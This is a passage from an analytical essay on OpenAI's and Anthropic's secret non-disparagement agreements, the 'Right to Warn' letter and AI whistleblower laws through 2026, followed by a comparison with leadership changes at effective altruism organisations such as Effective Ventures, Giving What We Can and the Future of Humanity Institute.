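Other commenters found less help in statutes. One cited a California law that protects people who disclose conduct they reasonably believe to be unlawful, which would cover harassment but not a general complaint that OpenAI was reckless. The same person cited a federal labour ruling against severance agreements that combine non-disparagement and confidentiality terms, but that ruling concerns workers' rights to organise and might not apply. Another commenter thought leavers could keep their equity without agreeing to silence by having their own lawyer draft a plain release of claims and sending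 it to OpenAI, since the joining papers, as quoted, required a release but did not require leavers to use OpenAI's wording.

The EA Forum lawyer urged California attorneys to study the contracts and leave their contact details for anyone who needed help. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer who had challenged similar clauses, offered his services.

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the release, later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But a departing employee with a week to decide, millions of dollars at stake and a ban on discussing the terms would have struggled to learn this, so the threat could work even if OpenAI would have lost in court.

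### The canaries post

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted on LessWrong on 30 May, estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreements and found only five who had publicly said they were released. It invited former employees who were free of such terms to say so. The idea came from "warrant canaries", statements that a company has never received a secret government demand for data, which it can remove if one arrives. As more former employees said they were free to speak, the silence of the rest would become stronger evidence that they were not.

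The post's main concern was that former employees who now worked in AI policy or safety evaluation could not credibly judge the company if they had promised never to criticise it. The post named Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute, Jade Leung at its UK counterpart, Jack Clark at Anthropic, Charlotte Stix at the evaluation group Apollo Research and Bilva Chandra at the US standards agency NIST.

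An earlier version also listed Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving, Remco Zwetsloot and Barnes. The first three said they had never signed, and Barnes said OpenAI had recently released her. The corrections show that the canary could work, but also that having worked at OpenAI was weak evidence that a particular person had signed.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements until recently, objected that the post misread the contract. The post said signers were barred from any action that might harm OpenAI's finances, but he took the "non-interference" term to prohibit only poaching business relationships. The wording supports his reading, since it lists relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and the like. However, the same clause banned disparaging statements to any third party, so an evaluator could reasonably have worried that publishing an unusually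 harsh assessment of an OpenAI model would breach it.

Hilton thought OpenAI had acted very badly but that criticising the company was not part of most of the named people's jobs. Others replied that the conflict of interest mattered even if it never changed a decision, because outsiders had no way to check. One commenter considered it a breach of trust to take a policy job without disclosing such an agreement. Another wanted evidence that the agreement had affected what the person said, such as a bland statement about OpenAI from someone later found to have kept quiet about a known problem because of the clause. That standard is fair for blaming an individual but too demanding for deciding whom to appoint. An employer filling an evaluation job can ask candidates to disclose any such agreement.

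Barnes, who was head of research at the evaluation organisation METR, doubted that the clause was the main thing keeping people from criticising labs. She had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she could not recall worrying about financial penalties. Three other pressures seemed stronger to her. Ordinary confidentiality agreements forbid criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab. Labs can also punish critics informally, for instance by collaborating less with them or making life harder for the critics' colleagues. And many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. If she is right, removing the non-disparagement terms would let people comment on public information but would change little about what they could reveal.

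Readers also disagreed about how many people OpenAI had released. Five of 500 possible signers, or 1%, had publicly confirmed their release, which looks suspicious, but few people may have wanted to announce it. One former employee said the email released them from the non-disparagement clause but apparently not from the ban on admitting that the clause existed, so they asked human resources for permission before saying anything. Hilton added that most people do not want to join a public controversy about a former employer.

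Piper replied in the comments that releases were widespread. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the change had all told her they had been released, and she saw no common trait that would have led OpenAI to single them out. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get the email but could get a release by asking. The exceptions were mutual agreements, which she said included Sutskever's and probably those of Anthropic's leaders who had come from OpenAI. Her sources' private reports are better evidence than a count of public announcements, though people willing to talk to a journalist may not be typical.

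### Anthropic's agreements

That summer Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also used concealed non-disparagement agreements. Citing private information, he said it had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

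Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

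Habryka called this last remark "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden signers to mention the clause. A former employee confirmed that their agreement had been "very explicit" about this, though they thought McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic then clarified that it meant only that everyone could now talk about the confidential agreements, and was not denying that it had ever used them. McCandlish's description was therefore wrong about at least one agreement, but there is no good evidence that he meant to deceive anyone.

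A startup founder commented that both severance templates he had received, one from a leading investor and one from a law firm, contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. He argued that companies use these clauses because dismissals often end in bitterness and employers cannot easily give their side in public. Refusing such an agreement usually means losing a few weeks' or months' extra pay, but people who refused OpenAI's risked losing years of earnings.

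This is the main difference between the two cases, and it makes OpenAI's conduct considerably worse. Anthropic's agreements also seem to have reached fewer people, since companies mostly offer severance to staff they dismiss, and one person who left Anthropic in mid-2023 had not received such an offer. But the secrecy did the same damage at both companies, because outsiders could not tell contented former employees from those who had agreed to keep quiet. Anthropic explained its policy only after Habryka raised the matter, more than a month after the first Vox report.

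### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

The signers wanted companies to end agreements that forbid risk-related criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with their boards, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They asked companies to let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Barnes similarly wanted protection for staff who reported safety concerns,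 even when this meant disclosing confidential information.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the allegations as thin. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI, but the signers described few specific incidents. A LessWrong commenter had similarly written that most criticism of OpenAI by then concerned the exit agreements themselves, and that even Kokotajlo had revealed little else the world needed to know.

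The letter made a good case for better reporting channels but gave outsiders little help in judging how dangerous OpenAI's conduct was. This was partly because the signers still had confidentiality obligations, which kept them from sharing most of the details that would have made their warnings persuasive.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the act bars AI developers from using contracts or policies to stop employees disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that such a risk or violation exists, and can report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people with authority inside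 the company.

California's law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a danger may not be covered.

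SB 53 would have done little for most people who left OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise the company publicly, but the law protects reports to officials and managers rather than posts on LessWrong. Complaints that a safety team lacked compute, or that leaders had the wrong priorities, would rarely count as evidence of a catastrophic risk.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower bar for protection, covering employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support, and his office has linked it to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double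 the pay they had lost. The bill was still in a Senate committee when LegisLetter updated its page in June 2026.

That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. In mid-September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reported that the United States still had no federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI.

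Existing state laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, though New York's law is broader. That September the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

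## Leadership changes at effective altruism organisations

Several of the effective altruism organisations that changed leaders in 2024 belonged to Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of British and American charities that served as the legal entity for about a dozen projects. These included the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours, and Giving What We Can. EV had taken money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in November 2022 and turned out to be a large fraud. Robinson (2024) wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that EV's management had not kept up with its growth. In mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer, and some projects spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid. After the collapse, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. In December 2023 Zach Robinson, who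 ran the US charity, announced in *EV updates* that EV had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. He also announced that EV's projects would become independent, probably within one to two years. Trustees who had stayed on for the crisis could now leave, and the projects needed permanent leaders and their own boards.

### Effective Ventures and the Centre for Effective Altruism

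*Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* (Gledhill, 2024) announced on 7 February that Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel would leave the UK board "within the coming weeks". Rob Gledhill, the UK charity's chief executive, said both had wanted to leave about a year earlier but had stayed to guide EV through the crisis and find new trustees. McCauley had also been one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman. Nobody in the thread mentioned this, and it is unlikely to be why she left EV, since by Gledhill's account she had wanted to leave well before that vote.

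Eli Rose moved from the US board to one of the two seats, and Johnstuart Winchell, who ran a free advertising service for non-profits, took the other. Nicole Ross was leaving the US board for similar reasons, and Anna Weldon of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects, had just joined it.

Gledhill also confirmed that Robinson would run CEA while remaining chief executive of EV US. *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (West, Rose and colleagues, 2023) had announced the appointment on 28 December, about seven weeks before he was due to start. Robinson later conceded that EV US and CEA should ideally have had different chief executives, partly to avoid conflicts of interest, but a long search had not found a suitable replacement for him at EV US.

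The February post got 48 karma, the forum's score of readers' votes, and only a few comments. One reader asked why EV found it so hard to recruit trustees. Another pointed out that two men and one woman were replacing three women. The user lincolnq, who had taken part in the decision, explained it more fully than the announcement had. He replied that few people wanted a demanding seat on the board of a charity that was closing down. He said he would have liked a better gender balance, but had agreed to accept the available candidates so that the existing trustees could leave.

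Readers questioned Robinson's appointment more closely. One commenter, calebp, praised him at length but had reservations about his past as a senior employee of Open Philanthropy, which provided most of CEA's money, and his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors. calebp worried that the Anthropic tie would make it harder for effective altruists to criticise the company. Another reader complained that many of the congratulations came from people connected to CEA and read like prepared statements.

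A third reader asked whether the outcome had been obvious from the start. Max Dalton, who had served on the search committee, answered that Robinson was among its five to ten most promising candidates at the outset, and that the committee had probably spent too long on the search.

### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation with more than 60 staff, announced on 17 July that Marcus Davis had already become its only chief executive. He had shared the job with his co-founder Peter Wildeford since 2018. Wildeford stayed to work on AI and kept his advisory role at a think tank that the organisation sponsored.

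Rethink Priorities attributed the decision to discussions about its future growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. On the organisation's site, Wildeford added that he could now focus on the areas where he felt "best suited to have an impact". Nobody said who had proposed the change or whether the two founders had disagreed. The forum post received 84 karma and no comments.

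### Giving What We Can

Giving What We Can (2024), which encourages people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, announced on 10 September that Luke Freeman would step down as chief executive on 3 October. Sjir Hoeijmakers had already taken over as interim chief executive on 2 September, and the boards said they had started looking for a permanent successor. On 15 November Giving What We Can announced that the boards had unanimously chosen Hoeijmakers, after the search committee interviewed five finalists.

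Freeman explained his reasons in a long letter on the forum. After four years in the job, he was running low on energy. He had suffered personal losses and had recently had his first child. The organisation had also just finished separating from EV, so he felt he had to either recommit for another three to five years or hand over to someone else. He thought supporters should not worry about the transition, partly because the team had done well under Hoeijmakers while Freeman was on parental leave.

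The letter received 417 karma and 26 comments, nearly all of them thanks. At least five commenters had worked or volunteered for Giving What We Can. Freeman had mentioned "substantial obstacles" over the previous 18 months, but no commenter asked what they were. They may have just been the work of leaving EV. He had also said he might want a more hands-on job, and by the following March he was promoting an AI safety election campaign in Australia.

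### 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy

In January 2024 the boards of EV approved Niel Bowerman as chief executive of 80,000 Hours. Brenton Mayer, the interim chief executive since late 2022, expected to stay as chief operations officer. *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, 2024) describes the selection in unusual detail, including the qualities on which the committee scored the top candidates and Bowerman's frankness about his weaknesses.

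Open Philanthropy introduced its new leadership team on 1 February. Howie Lempel, who had previously run 80,000 Hours and EV UK, became interim head of its work on global catastrophic risks. Zabel stepped down from leading a team within that area, after looking for an opportunity to do so for a year, and Rose became the team's interim leader. Within a week, Gledhill announced that she was leaving the EV UK board and that Rose would also be joining it.

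Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, left on 29 April for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The announcement came the same day, though he had stepped down as co-chief executive the previous July. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) said he was leaving because his work no longer involved much grantmaking and he wanted to continue analysing risks from AI. He moved to Anthropic in January 2025.

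### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005, and its researchers developed much of the thinking about existential risk that both forums draw on. In its closing statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed the closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty had stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

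*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024), an EA Forum post, excerpts a self-critical final report by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute. Sandberg wrote that the institute had not invested enough in university politics, had made serious missteps in dealing with other parts of Oxford, and had kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. In a personal essay quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, he compared the institute to a fish in a coral reef that had grown too big for its hole. Oxford thanked the researchers but did not explain its "difficult decision".

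Former staff disagreed about who was to blame for FHI's closure. Carrick Flynn, who had worked in FHI's administration, wrote that it took him 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. "FHI died because Oxford killed it," he concluded. The user Sean_o_h, who had worked there for four years, replied that the breakdown was not one-sided. He thought the largest cause was probably Bostrom's poor handling of relations with the faculty.

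Other users proposed different causes. One had heard gossip that the university disliked how many junior people the institute had hired for its AI governance and scholars' programmes, but someone else called this misleading or at best a small part of the story. In a separate quick take, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a reader sympathised with Oxford because some of the institute's work seemed closer to activism than research. The reader's example, a proposal for a national biosecurity institute, is weak support because academics often publish policy recommendations. Another asked whether public controversies about Bostrom had played a part. Sean_o_h doubted that they had helped, but said relations were already "highly dysfunctional" when he was consulted for a review, before the controversies arose.

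Much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy granted the institute in 2018 remained unspent because the faculty limited hiring, so lack of money was not the immediate problem. Hostility to the subject does not fully explain the closure either, because the Global Priorities Institute, which did similar research at Oxford, was still open. Flynn's and Sean_o_h's accounts are compatible, since an obstructive bureaucracy and poor diplomacy would each have made the other worse. Sean_o_h's account carries some extra weight because he was criticising his own former colleagues. But without the faculty's reasons, outsiders cannot say how much each side was to blame.

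### How these statements compare with those from OpenAI

In most of the effective altruism cases, the organisation announced the change itself, gave a reason, and either named a successor or described how it would find one. By contrast, Saunders and Kokotajlo left OpenAI without announcing it, and Sutskever and Leike explained little in their farewells.

The effective altruism announcements look more open than those about AI labs partly because most of them concerned leaders. When a chief executive leaves, a charity's board has to find a replacement and reassure donors, while a company has no such duty when a researcher resigns.

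After the OpenAI departures, readers wanted to know what the people leaving were hiding and whether they had signed any agreements. With Effective Ventures and the Centre for Effective Altruism, readers mostly accepted the stated reasons and asked instead about the new appointees' independence, the gender balance and the length of the search. The exception was the Future of Humanity Institute, which readers were still arguing about two weeks later.

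The gentler reception probably had more to do with familiarity than with fuller statements. Freeman's commenters included former colleagues who could vouch for him, whereas calebp thought most forum users did not know Robinson, and another reader asked what to read to learn Robinson's views. Rethink Priorities gave few details and faced no questions, while Sandberg's long, frank report started a dispute. These are only a few threads, though, and the lack of comments on Rethink Priorities may show indifference rather than trust.

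Familiarity can also discourage criticism. The reader who raised the gender balance at EV suspected that others shared his concern but kept quiet because criticism might hurt their chances of getting grants or jobs. He offered no evidence, but the worry is plausible in a community where Zabel, Rose, Lempel and Robinson had all worked at both the main funder and an organisation it supported. A friendly thread there is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than it would be if commenters had no grants or jobs at stake.

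### What friendly announcements can leave out

The clearest example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and now gave priority to public communication and policy. In June, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematical theory of reasoning agents, would be "parting ways" with it to continue as independent researchers.

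In August, team member abramdemski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found funding. Engaging with the decision had also taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a reader of the first would probably have assumed the choice was mutual. MIRI had been open about its change of strategy but much less open about what it meant for the researchers.

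EV was more direct about Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from its US board in 2023. In *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board*, it said she had left over disagreements with the boards' strategy and planned to write about them. But in April 2024, Kagan wrote in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* that she had decided against a full account, because it would have serious downsides for her and she did not think it would change anything. She did say that some leaders in effective altruism had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and then shown no interest in reform or investigation after the fraud came out. One reader asked which mistakes she meant and who had made them. Without a full account, outsiders may never learn enough to judge the conflict, even though EV acknowledged it.

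In October 2024 Robinson wrote that the membership of both EV boards had changed completely since FTX collapsed. The reasons he listed included burnout, a wish to do other work, disagreements with leaders, a claim of misconduct that the board had investigated, and conflicts of interest that kept trustees out of FTX business. He did not say which reasons applied to whom, so the list gives no grounds for doubting Gledhill's explanation of the February departures. It does show that the turnover as a whole was less harmonious than that announcement alone would suggest.

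From November 2022, on its lawyers' advice, EV also required staff and trustees to get approval for any public statement about FTX. In the thread on Robinson's appointment, calebp said that EV had stopped him from posting several things and that he had spent tens of hours revising text for the lawyers, though he thought the policy was probably reasonable. Ben West, CEA's outgoing interim head, found the reviews annoying but could not recall EV ever blocking him.

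These rules were much milder than OpenAI's exit agreements. A CEA employee described them on the forum the month they began, and EV relaxed them substantially within a few months. But they covered the subject that forum readers most wanted their leaders to discuss candidly.
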